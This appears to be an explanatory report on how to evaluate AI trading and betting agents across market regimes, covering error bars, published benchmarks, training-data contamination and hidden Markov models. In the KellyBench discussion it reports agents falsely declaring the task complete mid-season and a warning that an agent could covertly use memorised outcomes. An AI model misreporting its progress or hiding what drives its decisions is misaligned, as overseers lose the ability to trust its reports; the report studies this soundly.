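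The correction can be much larger when clusters are big. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analyses 25,028 scored rows that came from only 500 questions and finds a design effect of 30.8, so the rows carry about as much information as 800 independent ones. Developers can compute clustered standard errors with existing tools such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models.

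However, the method is unreliable when there are very few visits. With a single crisis, the deviations from the crisis mean add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. An evaluator who trusted this result would be most confident when they had the least data.

Two crises are hardly better. Suppose an agent scores 80% in one and 70% in another of the same length. The formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so with the usual multiplier of 1.96 the range is 75% plus or minus 7 points. The appropriate calculation for two observations uses a standard error of 5 points and a multiplier of 12.7, which gives plus or minus 64 points.

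Plenty of calm data doesn't make up for too few crisis visits when comparing the two regimes. Economists face the same problem when a policy affects only one or two regions. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more when only one cluster received the treatment. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes a workaround that estimates the size of random errors from the many untreated regions, assuming that errors in the treated ones have the same distribution. That would be a poor assumption for an agent, because a crisis may well make its results more erratic.

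Even results from five clusters should be interpreted cautiously. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports narrow intervals from five datasets but attributes them to the similarity of those five, not to a large effective sample. If one agent beats another in every crisis, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.25 with three crises, and at least six are needed for it to fall below 0.05.

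### Resampling in blocks

Evaluators often use a bootstrap to estimate error bars for figures such as maximum drawdown, where no convenient formula for the error exists. They draw pieces of the record at random, with replacement, until they have an artificial record of the original length. They calculate the figure for thousands of such records and use its spread as the error bar. Drawing single days would scatter the days of each crisis across the artificial record, so a block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive days.

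The blocks should be a good deal longer than a visit. For the two-state version of Alzahrani's market, the formula above shows how much of the true standard error of the crisis share a block bootstrap would typically recover from a very long record:

| Block length | Share of the true standard error |
|---|---|
| **5 days** | 24% |
| **21 days** | 46% |
| **45 days (the mean visit)** | 62% |
| **135 days** | 83% |
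| **450 days** | 95% |

A 1,500-day record holds only three complete blocks of 450 days, too few to resample usefully. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) notes that blocks must get longer as the record grows and that results can be sensitive to the choice of length. An evaluator should therefore try several lengths and report whether the error bar keeps growing as the blocks get longer.

Another option is to cut the record where the regimes change. *Regenerative bootstrap for $\beta$-null recurrent Markov chains* (2024) describes a method that cuts a record each time the chain returns to a chosen state and drops the incomplete pieces at both ends. If the cuts fall at the start of each crisis, every complete piece contains one crisis and the calm after it. A record with two crises then yields only one complete piece, and a record with one crisis yields none.

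Long blocks also cannot make up for having only one crisis in the record. Some of the artificial records will contain that crisis twice and others not at all, so the crisis share will vary, but the agent's crisis score will always come from the same crash. With two whole crises to draw from, the average score can never fall below the worse of the two. If the record has no crisis, none of the artificial records will have one, so the bootstrap will estimate a crisis share of zero with zero error, and other methods are needed to set a limit on how common crises could be.

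When there are enough visits, the bootstrap should resample both visits and seeds, because averaging over the seeds first can make the interval too narrow. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long records of people and households, averaging first gave one effect an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling households and seeds together widened it to −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the study reported no effect.

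### What to report

Miller advises printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For an agent in changing conditions, that means giving the number of visits to each regime, the length of each visit and the number of seeds run on each. With invented results for a 1,500-day record, a report could look like this:

| Regime | Visits | Days in each visit | Seeds per visit | Score in each visit |
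|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm** | 3 | 610+, 540, 285+ | 5 | 92%, 93%, 91% |
| **Crisis** | 2 | 48, 17 | 5 | 84%, 70% |

The plus signs mark visits that the start or end of the record cut short. Weighting the crisis scores by days gives 80%, and weighting the two crises equally gives 77%, so the report should state which average it uses. The day-weighted average is suited to forecasting total results, and the equal-weight average to describing a typical crisis.

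*From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents, comes fairly close to this format. It tests one model on ten windows of about 43 trading days each, chosen to cover different regimes, with five seeds per window, and it reports both counts. But its significance tests pair results by window and seed, so they can count the same stretch of market several times. Averaging the results across seeds within each window before testing would avoid this.

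With only a few visits, printing every visit's score is better than calculating an interval. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) does something similar with three seeds and eight tasks. It calculates an interval that excludes zero but does not rely on it, giving more weight to the effect having the same sign for all three seeds. For the agent in the table, printing both scores shows that it scored 84% in one crisis and 70% in the other, and that nobody yet knows which is more typical.

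## Checking which regimes a published evaluation covered

Few published evaluations print a score for each visit, so readers usually have to work out for themselves which regimes a test covered. Five questions help:

| Question | A good report gives | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Which dates did the test cover?** | The first and last day of every run | A length without dates, or runs that stopped early |
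| **What conditions held?** | A separate score for each, and the rule that defines them | One overall score |
| **How many visits were there?** | The number of separate crashes or outages | Only the number of days, trades or seeds |
| **Who chose the window, and when?** | A rule fixed before anyone saw results | Dates or assets picked afterwards |
| **What had the model already read?** | Each model's training cutoff beside the test dates | Dates for the supplied documents only |

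Trading and betting agents are good practice cases because anyone can look up past share prices and match results. Most trading studies report a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility and scaled to a year, usually after subtracting the interest on a safe asset.

### Twenty years of shares, one bear year

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers much more history than most evaluations. Its test system, FINSABER, runs strategies on US shares from 2004 to the end of 2023 and includes companies that later left the market. The paper compares two language-model agents, FinMem and FinAgent, with thirteen other strategies, the simplest of which buys a share and holds it. On randomly chosen companies, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for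 FinMem.

They then sorted calendar years by the change in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, between the first and last trading days. A rise of at least 20% made a bull year, a fall of at least 20% made a bear year, and anything else was sideways. The average Sharpe ratios were:

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy and hold** | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| **FinAgent** | 0.12 | −0.38 |
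| **FinMem** | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. They also say FinAgent halved buy and hold's bear-market shortfall, but in their own figures FinAgent did worse, at −0.38 against −0.28 for buy and hold.

The number of visits is a bigger problem. The paper does not list its bear years, but only 2008 qualifies when its rule is applied to the index's closing prices. In 2022 the index fell from 4,796.56 to 3,839.50, or 19.95%, which just misses the threshold. It ended 2020 about 15% up, so the pandemic crash counts as part of a sideways year. The bear-year scores therefore cover only one visit, the financial crisis, no matter how many shares the agents traded during it. The bull-year scores are better supported, because at least four years qualify (2013, 2019, 2021 and 2023).

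The Sharpe ratio is also a poor way to compare losses. Ignoring interest, an agent that loses 10% with a volatility of 10% scores −1.0, while one that loses 30% with a volatility of 60% scores −0.5, although it lost three times as much. So FinMem's −0.97 doesn't show that it lost more money than buy and hold. The comparison would need the agents' actual losses or drawdowns in 2008 to support the claim that they were too aggressive.

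Both agents ran on GPT-4o or its smaller version, which date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would trade. Sorting results by regime is still worth copying, but it would work better to divide the regimes at market peaks and troughs than by calendar year.

### A year without a crash

Qu and Chen (2026) tested newer models over a much shorter period in *CLQT*. Five language models managed portfolios drawn from 72 large US companies, making decisions every two weeks from 16 June 2025 to 12 June 2026, for 26 rounds. An S&P 500 index fund gained 27% over that time and never fell more than 8.9% from a peak. Qu and Chen counted only four or five rounds as under stress.

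Qu and Chen also tested which modules mattered in one agent. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and had separate modules for news, economic data, memory of earlier decisions and so on. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.26, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across repeated runs, so they treated ±0.42 as the range of noise.

Qu and Chen switched off six modules one at a time, and then in groups. The average Sharpe ratio rose after every removal, by 0.09 to 0.66. The average changes for memory (+0.52) and economic data (+0.66) were outside the noise band, but some individual runs fell inside it, so the researchers counted neither as a real effect. An agent with little left except its investment rules and cost controls did about as well as the full version.

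The modules could still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news module costs 1% of the portfolio each calm year because it makes the agent sell too readily, but saves 15% in a crash that comes once every ten years. The module costs 9 points over the nine calm years and saves 15 in the crash year, so it is worth having. But in nine out of ten one-year tests, the agent would do better without it.

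Qu and Chen make a similar argument. They expect news to matter most at turning points and memory to help when an agent passes through several regimes, but the year they tested had few opportunities for either, and their results don't show that the modules are useful. They also say that the agents' cautious portfolios win "decisively in a drawdown", but the market's worst fall that year was under 9%. The full agent's worst fall was only 4.1%, which is encouraging, but it could perform quite differently in a 30% crash.

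The noise band is also too narrow for conclusions about other years, because reruns replay the same market history. Even if daily returns were independent, a Sharpe ratio measured over T years would have a standard error of about 1/√T, or about 1 after one year. Comparing two versions of an agent on the same days cancels part of that error but doesn't show how either version would behave in a crash.

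### What 18 trading studies reported

A one-year test is long for studies of LLM trading agents. In a critical review, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 18 studies for six threats to validity. In eight of the ten studies that used real market prices and gave complete dates, the longest continuous test lasted less than 365 days.

To pass the review's check on regimes, a study only had to define at least two periods with different conditions and report results for each. According to the review's abstract, main text and conclusion, four of the 14 studies the check applied to passed. But its table of totals lists six, and its grid of individual judgments also marks FinCon and TiMi as passing. According to the main text, FinCon falls short because it defined only one period, of high volatility, and TiMi because its four cases were different trading pairs,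 not different periods. Four is therefore the right count, and the studies that passed are CryptoTrade, FS-ReasoningAgent, HedgeAgents and InvestorBench.

This check was fairly easy to pass. InvestorBench passed by comparing a bullish, a bearish and a mixed period for a single asset, even though it did not report how much repeated runs varied. Xu and colleagues also chose the 18 studies by hand to cover the main types of design, so four out of 14 is not an estimate for the whole field.

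In their March 2026 survey, *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Pham reached a similar verdict on a partly overlapping set of systems. They call the problem "regime-shift blindness" and make regime coverage one of five minimum standards. None of the systems they scored met more than two. They consider HedgeAgents' test from 2021 to 2023 the best evidence across regimes, although its reported return of 405% leaves out trading costs.

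### Windows chosen with hindsight

Nguyen and Pham's most extreme example is TradingAgents, a team of language-model agents with reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21. Its test covered Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares from January to March 2024. Nguyen and Pham attribute the scores to a rally in all three shares. Alphabet, Amazon and the market as a whole did rise that quarter, but Apple's shares fell by about 8%, so the rally cannot be the whole explanation.

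Readers could not have spotted this from the usual error bar, which covers only day-to-day luck within one quarter. With 61 trading days, a 95% interval around these Sharpe ratios is roughly ±4, so even the lowest is clearly above zero.

Small changes to a test can also have large effects. FinMem's developers reported a gain of 23.3% on Microsoft shares between October 2022 and April 2023. In a test that ran two months longer, FinMem lost 22.0%, while the shares gained 32.6%. Nguyen and Pham say the loss came from a controlled re-evaluation by FINSABER, but Li and colleagues say they took that figure from the FinCon paper. The two results therefore came from different teams, and the extra two months may not be the only cause of the difference. When Li and colleagues reran FinMem over the original dates, it lost 7.1% with GPT-4o mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o. FinMem's result was evidently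 fragile, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of the swing was due to the dates.

The choice of assets or settings can also rely on hindsight. According to Xu and colleagues, CryptoTrade justified its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although its tests by regime covered periods in 2023. FinMem chose the agent's risk setting by comparing which one earned the most during the test itself.

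An agent's own failures can determine which rounds its score covers. The highest Sharpe ratio in Qu and Chen's study was 9.82, from an agent running on Qwen3. That agent completed only 5 of its 26 rounds because it kept calling the same analysis tools until it ran out of room to work. A reader should therefore check that every agent finished the same rounds before comparing their scores.

### One football season

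Betting agents have the same problem. In Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a benchmark from April 2026, agents bet their way through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. They received decades of earlier match data, and each new set of results as the season went on. Five models played the season five times each:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
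| **GPT-5.4** | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| **GLM-5** | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made money, and 6 lost everything. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5%, so an agent with no special insight would lose money on average.

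One season is enough to expose mistakes that an agent could make in any season because they don't depend on the football. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for deciding how much to bet, never managed to use it, and accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on one match. In 8 of the 25 runs, the agent declared the task complete while the season was still going. The results also refute any claim that these models, set up this way, can reliably beat a bookmaker.

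However, one season can't show how much the same agents would lose in another. All 25 runs used the same fixtures, and Grady and colleagues acknowledge that pooling the runs overstates the significance of differences between models. The season was also unusual, with 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and 82 draws instead of the usual 97. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent systematically misjudged the chances of draws or outsiders. An agent that expected the usual number of draws may therefore have done worse than it would have in a typical year.

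Resampling an evaluation's results doesn't add regimes it didn't cover. The evaluation estimated the range of possible outcomes for Claude Opus 4.6 by repeatedly picking one of its five runs and drawing matchday returns from it at random. About 33% of the simulated seasons ended in profit, but all of the simulations used returns from the 2023–24 season.

The same caution applies to the human results. A specialist with two years' experience with football models earned 5.1%, more than any AI model's average, but made only 39 bets. Those bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall, according to the specialist's own model.

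KellyBench includes a season from a different regime, 2020–21, most of which English clubs played without crowds. Home advantage had weakened when crowds disappeared the previous spring. But the benchmark reserves that season, 2000–01 and 2010–11 for training agents. Since a run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000, a researcher who can afford only five runs would learn more about regimes by testing five seasons once each. The benchmark would need more held-out seasons for that.

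### What the model has already read

Another problem with historical tests is that a language model's training data may include the outcomes. Grady and colleagues blocked internet access and told the agents to bet by explicit rules, but neither measure removes what a model learned in training. All five models had training cutoffs after the season ended. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered Manchester City beating Burnley 3–0, but it still followed its statistical model.

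The researchers found no sign that agents had exploited such knowledge. They warn that an agent that hid its use of the knowledge could be hard to catch, for instance if it remembered that the season had many goals and lowered its estimates for draws without saying why.

Memorization is probably a worse problem for tests on crashes than for tests on calm periods. People write much more about a crash than about an uneventful month, so a language model's training data probably includes many accounts of which shares fell in early 2020, how central banks responded and when prices recovered. An agent that sells airline shares in a simulated February 2020 may be recalling the crash instead of reasoning. Memorization may therefore raise an agent's scores more in crises than in calm periods, and hide a weakness in crises that comparing the two should reveal.

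Most trading studies disclose little about what their models might remember. In the review by Xu and colleagues, 11 of the 16 eligible studies disclosed nothing relevant, and none documented it for every model and test period. Reviewers sometimes disagree about the same study. Nguyen and Pham credit TradingAgents with controlling for contamination, but Xu and colleagues found no relevant disclosure in it.

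Supplying only documents from before each simulated date is necessary, but it doesn't affect what the model already knows. Xu and colleagues discuss several other controls, all of them partial. Hiding company names and dates can leave enough clues to identify the episode. Asking a model what it remembers can prove that it knows something, but it may also know things it fails to recall when asked. Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a chosen date, if they can trust the documents' dates, but that wouldn't be the model an operator wants to use.

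Testing only on events after the training cutoff is more convincing. Qu and Chen did this for four of their five models, and the fifth, Qwen3, had a cutoff in the same month the test began. But evaluators can't measure the effect of memory by only comparing scores before and after the cutoff, because market conditions may also have changed, as Xu and colleagues point out. A lower score after the cutoff could mean that memory helped less or that the market was harder.

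Recent history also contains few regimes. The 20 years in FINSABER include three falls of at least 20% from a market peak, but GPT-4o's training data probably covered all of them. The training data for Qu and Chen's models contained little or nothing about the test year, but that year had no such fall. In the synthetic market described earlier, most single years contain no crisis. If a developer replaces its model every six months, no version will have more than six months of history that is not in its training data while it is in use.

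A contaminated test can still provide evidence of weakness. If memory can only help, an agent that does badly in a crash it has read about would probably do no better in an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues and Grady and colleagues both use this argument to defend their negative results. The argument is reasonable, although a model could also misremember events or apply the lessons of one crash to another that developed differently. A good score is much less trustworthy, because the agent may have remembered the outcome. Invented scenarios avoid this problem, but evaluators then have to show that the scenarios are realistic.

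### Live tests

In a live test, agents commit to their decisions before anyone knows the outcome, so they cannot remember it or look it up. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for forecasts before every match of the 2026 football World Cup. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, 2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a virtual $100 to bet on each of the same 104 matches. Those two models are newer than the Claude and GPT models in KellyBench.

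Ding found that the models differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty and chose their bets, even when their predictions were similar. After wrong picks, they reported an error of their own 36% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. These results don't update KellyBench's, because KellyBench agents had to build statistical models and manage one pot of money over a whole season. The World Cup tests also cover only one 39-day tournament.

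Live tests of trading agents are short too, and the market conditions they cover depend on luck because organisers can't schedule a crash. According to Xu and colleagues, Agent Market Arena ran in August and September 2025 with two shares and two cryptocurrencies, and DeepFund covered March and April 2025 with a later extension. DeepFund's dates included the sharp fall in US shares after the tariff announcement of 2 April. Qu and Chen's year-long test began that June and missed it.

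Live results can also leave out trading costs. DeepFund and LiveTradeBench, another live benchmark, both exclude trading fees, and LiveTradeBench also excludes the gap between buying and selling prices. Live testing keeps a model from benefiting from remembered outcomes, but the results may still differ from what an investor would have earned.

Keeping the agent unchanged is also difficult. Qu and Chen added a live test of 12 agents, which lasted 18 trading days in June and July 2026. Partway through, they changed the agents' prompts and how the software handled failed decisions. They disclosed this and reported one affected measure separately for the periods before and after the changes. Such changes would be hard to avoid in a test that lasted years, and by the second crash the agent might be very different from the one tested in the first.

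Even if the agent stayed the same, live testing would be too slow to cover rare regimes. In the synthetic market, a crisis begins about once every four years, so observing the six needed for a significant sign test would take about 22 years.

Live testing is still worth starting early, because a team can't later record what its agent would have done before anyone knew the outcome. When a new version comes out, the team could also keep the old one running in simulation. Neither version would have the next crash in its training data, and the team could compare their decisions over the same days.

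## Finding regimes in logs that no one has labelled

A team may have a crisis in its logs without knowing when it began or ended. To score the agent separately in each regime, the team has to work out the dates from the logs. It chooses signals that describe the environment, fits a model that divides the logs into regimes, and checks the result against outside evidence.

### Choosing the signals

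The signals used to identify regimes should describe the agent's surroundings, not its results. If an evaluator sorts 1,000 days by the agent's score and labels the worst 50 a crisis, the agent will score low in the "crisis" even if those days were just bad luck. Another agent would have a different set of worst days, so the evaluator couldn't compare how the two agents handle a crisis.

For trading agents, the natural signals are market data. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, November 2026), a study of portfolio agents, used eight, including share-price volatility, the fall from the last peak, a proxy for credit risk, and the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for US shares. More signals don't always help. *ASRI* (Farzulla and Maksakov, 2026) combined four components into a stress index for cryptocurrency markets. A random crisis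 day scored higher than a random non-crisis day 86.6% of the time on this index and 87.5% of the time on the VIX alone. The data contained only four crises, too few to detect a small advantage for either index.

For service agents, good candidate signals are the error rates and response times of the tools the agent calls, traffic volume, and the mix of requests. Some of these depend partly on the agent. An agent that retries every failed call adds to the traffic, and the surge of help requests in the San Francisco blackout came from Waymo's own cars. Such a signal may work well as an alarm for the operator, but the power company's outage reports would be a fairer basis for comparing two fleets.

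Steady growth in a signal can produce false regimes. If a fleet's traffic rises every month, a model with three regimes will probably divide the record into early, middle and late periods that never recur. Farzulla and Maksakov warn that the three regimes in their own index, all with persistence above 97%, may reflect such a trend.

Allain and Kogelbauer (2026), in *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation*, deal with trends by comparing each month's change in a signal with its recent average. But credit spreads (the extra interest companies pay compared with the government) widen early in a crisis and then stay wide, so a model that uses only changes may stop detecting a crisis before it ends. That could be one reason crises in one of their main models lasted only 2.4 months on average.

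### Holidays as partly known regimes

An online shop knows the date of Black Friday years ahead, but not whether traffic will double or increase fivefold, or what customers will ask. A model that isn't given the calendar may group a quiet Christmas Day with an outage because traffic is low in both.

The simplest remedy is to add calendar variables, so that the model compares traffic with what is normal for that date. Another is to let the switching probabilities depend on the date, which suits effects that start before the holiday, such as Christmas shopping. *Markov Switching* (Song and Woźniak, 2020) describes explanatory variables as a common way to extend these models.

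An evaluator can also fix the regime on known dates and have the model estimate only the regime's effects. For example, Allain and Kogelbauer treat October 2008, November 2008 and March 2020 as known crisis months. The same technique would work for holidays or recorded outages. But three years of logs contain only three Christmases, so any estimate of Christmas's effect will be rough.

### Hamilton's filter

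Economists took up this approach after Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, applied it to US economic growth. Hamilton assumed that average growth switched between regimes at random, and inferred the timing of the switches from the growth figures alone. In the postwar data, the economy alternated between positive and negative growth, and Hamilton suggested using the model to define recessions objectively. A typical recession permanently lowered output by about 3%.

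The calculation at the heart of the method, known as the Hamilton filter, updates the probability of each regime whenever a new observation arrives:

predicted probability of k = Σ over j of (filtered probability of j × probability of switching from j to k)

filtered probability of k = predicted probability of k × likelihood under k / (the same product summed over all regimes)

In a hypothetical market, the chance that another calm day follows a calm day is 99%, and the chance that another crisis day follows a crisis day is 95%. Daily returns are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1% on calm days and 3% on crisis days. On Friday evening, the probability of a crisis is 10%, and on Monday the market falls by 3%.

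| Step | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Friday's filtered probability** | 90% | 10% |
| **Predict Monday's regime** | 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 89.6% | 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 10.4% |
| **Likelihood of a 3% fall** | 0.0044 | 0.0807 |
| **Weigh (multiply the two rows above)** | 0.0040 | 0.0084 |
| **Normalise (divide by the total, 0.0124)** | 32% | 68% |

A 3% fall is about 18 times as likely in a crisis as in calm, so it raises the probability of a crisis from 10% to 68%. If there is then a rise of only 0.5% on Tuesday, the same calculation lowers the probability to 41%.

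The total, 0.0124, is the probability density that the model assigned to Monday's return before that return was known. Multiplying the totals for all days gives the likelihood of the whole record, which measures how well the model fits.

### Fitting the model

The filter needs the switching probabilities and the volatility of each regime, which nobody can read directly from an unlabelled log. The Baum–Welch algorithm estimates them by alternating between guessing the regimes and updating the numbers. Alswaidan, Jin and Varner (2026), in *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, a June 2026 study of US shares, ran it as follows:

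1. Sort the daily returns by size, cut them into as many equal groups as there are regimes, and use each group to set one regime's starting values. Make all switching probabilities equal.
2. Run the filter forwards through the record, then make a second pass backwards. This gives each day's smoothed probability of each regime, which takes later days into account.
3. Recalculate each regime's mean and variance, weighting each day by its smoothed probability. A day with a 68% probability of crisis counts as 0.68 of a crisis day and 0.32 of a calm day.
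4. Recalculate each switching probability as the expected number of such switches divided by the expected number of days on which one could have happened.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the logarithm of the likelihood changes by less than 0.0001.

If γ_t(k) is the smoothed probability of regime k on day t and x_t is that day's return, the new mean in step 3 is

mean of k = Σ γ_t(k) × x_t / Σ γ_t(k).

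An exact round of this loop never makes the fit worse, but the loop can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Researchers therefore run it from several starting points and keep the best result. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), for example, used 15 random starts for a three-regime model of the US market. A useless fit can also have the highest likelihood. If one regime shrinks around a single day, its variance approaches zero and the likelihood grows without limit, so the software needs a minimum variance.

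Step 4 is unreliable when the log contains few visits to a regime. Suppose a log has 72 crisis days and two exits from crisis. The estimated chance of leaving is 2/72 a day, so the estimated mean visit is 36 days. With one exit, it would be 72 days. If the only crisis is still going on when the log ends, the estimated chance of leaving may be zero, which would mean that crises never end.

### When the data can identify the regimes

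Logs can distinguish two regimes only if the recorded signals differ between them. A condition that changes how well the agent's actions work but does not affect any recorded signal will stay hidden however long the log is.

Regimes are also much easier to find if they persist. Suppose the only signal is whether a traffic light is dark, and 2% of lights are dark. If regimes changed independently every hour, the record would look the same whether there was one regime with 2% dark lights or two, one with 1% for nine-tenths of the time and another with 11% for the rest. When regimes persist, dark lights bunch together, and the amount of bunching helps to distinguish the two explanations.

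Fitting a model with too many regimes causes a related problem. If the data come from one regime and the model has two, many different parameter values for the second regime fit equally well. The usual significance tests then fail, which is why Song and Woźniak call testing one regime against two "highly cumbersome".

### Why the regimes have no names

A fitted model's states have only numbers, so an evaluator has to decide which one to call a crisis. The numbering can differ between two runs on the same data, because swapping states 1 and 2, with all their parameters, leaves the likelihood unchanged. To name the states consistently, Yıldız and colleagues called the one with the highest average VIX the crisis and, of the other two, the one with the higher share returns the bull market.

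Refitting with new data can also change what a state contains. Allain and Kogelbauer describe a state that at first represents a credit crisis but later also includes months of rising commodity prices. An evaluator who kept the old name would then combine the agent's results from two different conditions.

They tested three ways to keep the names stable, refitting their models every month from 1990 to April 2026. One fitted the states freely and then matched them to descriptions of crisis, inflation, expansion and "fragile" markets, in which shares rise despite growing signs of stress. Another restricted the values each state could take. The third guided the fit with descriptions and 14 example months, or anchors. For one type of HMM, the results outside the anchor months were:

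| Method | Share of all months called crisis | Crisis months in a US recession | Fragile months in a US recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match names after fitting** | 14.4% | 15.1% | 17.1% |
| **Restrict each state** | 4.8% | 25.0% | 0% |
| **Use anchor months** | 22.5% | 15.9% | 0% |

Matching names to the states afterwards produced a "fragile" state that coincided with recessions more often than the "crisis" state did. Restricting the states put 79% of months into expansion and only four months into the fragile state, far too few to score an agent on. Anchoring gave the most sensible names, and a simple investment rule based on it had a Sharpe ratio of 1.19, compared with 0.98 for matching and 0.83 for restriction.

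But the state names are still only approximate. The published percentages imply that about 14 recession months outside the anchors fell into the crisis state and about 14 into expansion. Some mismatch is reasonable because recessions and market crises differ, but an agent's "expansion" score would include a good number of recession months.

The anchors also came from hindsight. Allain and Kogelbauer let each anchor influence the fit only after 12 months, so they could check how the model had classified it before then. The model's classifications had matched the anchors for all four crisis months and all three expansion months, but it had also classified the three fragile months and the three inflation months of 2022 as crises.

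### Alternatives to the hidden Markov model

An HMM is a good default for conditions that come and go, because it pools all visits to a regime and gives a probability for each. Other methods make different assumptions about time:

| Method | Assumption about time | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| **HMM** | A regime is equally likely to end at every step | Recurring regimes with irregular lengths |
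| **Semi-Markov model** | The chance of ending depends on how long the visit has lasted | Many visits, or regimes with typical lengths |
| **Change-point detection** | The record breaks into stretches, each with its own parameters | New conditions that may never return |
| **Jump model** | Every switch carries a fixed penalty | Stable labels from noisy signals |
| **Clustering** | None | A quick look, or records with no useful order |

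In an HMM, the most likely length of a visit to a regime is always a single step. The model also assigns an outage that has lasted 20 hours the same expected time left as one that has just begun, whereas real outages may well get closer to repair as time passes. *Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH* (2026) cites evidence from 1994 that the age of a growth regime in the US economy affected its chance of ending.

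A semi-Markov model estimates the distribution of visit lengths directly. It became known in finance through a dispute over the size of daily share price moves, which stays correlated for a long time. According to Alswaidan and colleagues, Rydén and others found that this correlation fades too quickly in HMMs with two or three regimes, and Bulla and Bulla fixed the problem with a semi-Markov model.

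Alswaidan and colleagues' results favour the semi-Markov model less than they seem to. They simulated 1,000 price histories from each model and tested whether the returns had the same distribution as the real ones. On later data, 91.0% of the semi-Markov histories passed, compared with 78.0% for an HMM with normally distributed returns. But histories made by drawing past days at random passed 91.8% of the time, because the order of days doesn't affect the test. Their measure of how well each model reproduced correlation over time is more relevant to regimes. On that measure, the average error was 0.046 for the HMM and 0.063 for both the semi-Markov model and the random days. In this comparison, the semi-Markov model's extra flexibility had no visible benefit for reproducing persistence. An evaluator whose logs contain two visits to a crisis regime couldn't estimate the distribution of visit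 lengths anyway.

Change-point detection looks for the dates when a signal's behaviour changed. In the version that Song and Woźniak mention, the process starts in the first state, and in such models it normally moves forward without returning to an earlier one. This suits a software migration or a permanent price change. However, the method treats two similar outages as unrelated, so the evaluator must group them afterwards to count them as visits to the same regime.

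A jump model assigns each step to a regime by minimising

Σ (distance from the regime's typical signals)² + penalty × number of switches.

Suppose the penalty is 4 for labelling a strange hour normal, 0 for labelling it an outage, and 3 for each switch between labels. The method labels a single strange hour among normal ones as normal, because that adds 4, while switching to outage and back would add 6. It labels two strange hours in a row as an outage, because calling both normal would add 8. The method is easy to understand and ignores blips, but the evaluator has to choose the switching penalty, which determines the shortest visit to a regime that the model can detect.

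Clustering drops the switching term and groups steps by their signals alone, so it tends to switch labels too often. With the same smoothing applied to both, Allain and Kogelbauer's anchored clustering model changed labels 145 times over 435 monthly steps, compared with 112 for the matching HMM. Smoothing the clustering results over time partly explains why the difference isn't larger.

The choice of method can change which crises an evaluator finds. In *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization*, Raj (2025) fitted several methods to the same yearly market data. One regime in a clustering model covered the 1973–74 oil crisis and 2008, while one in a hidden Markov model covered 1987, 2001 and 2020. Raj took both as confirmation that the regimes were realistic, but the disagreement is at least as good a reason for caution. If an agent's crisis score changes a lot between two reasonable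 methods, the evaluator should report both scores.

### How many regimes to use

Adding regimes always lets a model fit the past at least as well, so the likelihood alone can't determine the number. A common solution is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of observations) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

An HMM with K regimes and one normally distributed signal has K(K−1) switching probabilities, K means and K variances, ignoring its starting probabilities. That makes 6 parameters for two regimes, 12 for three and 42 for six.

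Alswaidan and colleagues compared models with 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 regimes on ten years of daily prices for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The three-regime model had the best BIC. When they fitted the models to earlier data and measured the likelihood of later data, three and six regimes were practically tied and 18 did much worse. They chose three because it was simpler. Three was the smallest number in this comparison, so the result is good evidence against models with many regimes but doesn't show that three regimes are better than two.

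BIC is particularly likely to miss rare regimes. With 2,516 days of data, going from two regimes to three adds 6 parameters, so the log-likelihood must rise by at least 6 × ln(2,516) / 2, or about 23.5, to justify the third. If the third regime explains only a ten-day crash, and each of those days adds 2 to the log-likelihood, the gain is 20. The two-regime model would then have the better BIC, and the crash would not get its own regime, although it may be the one the evaluator cares about most.

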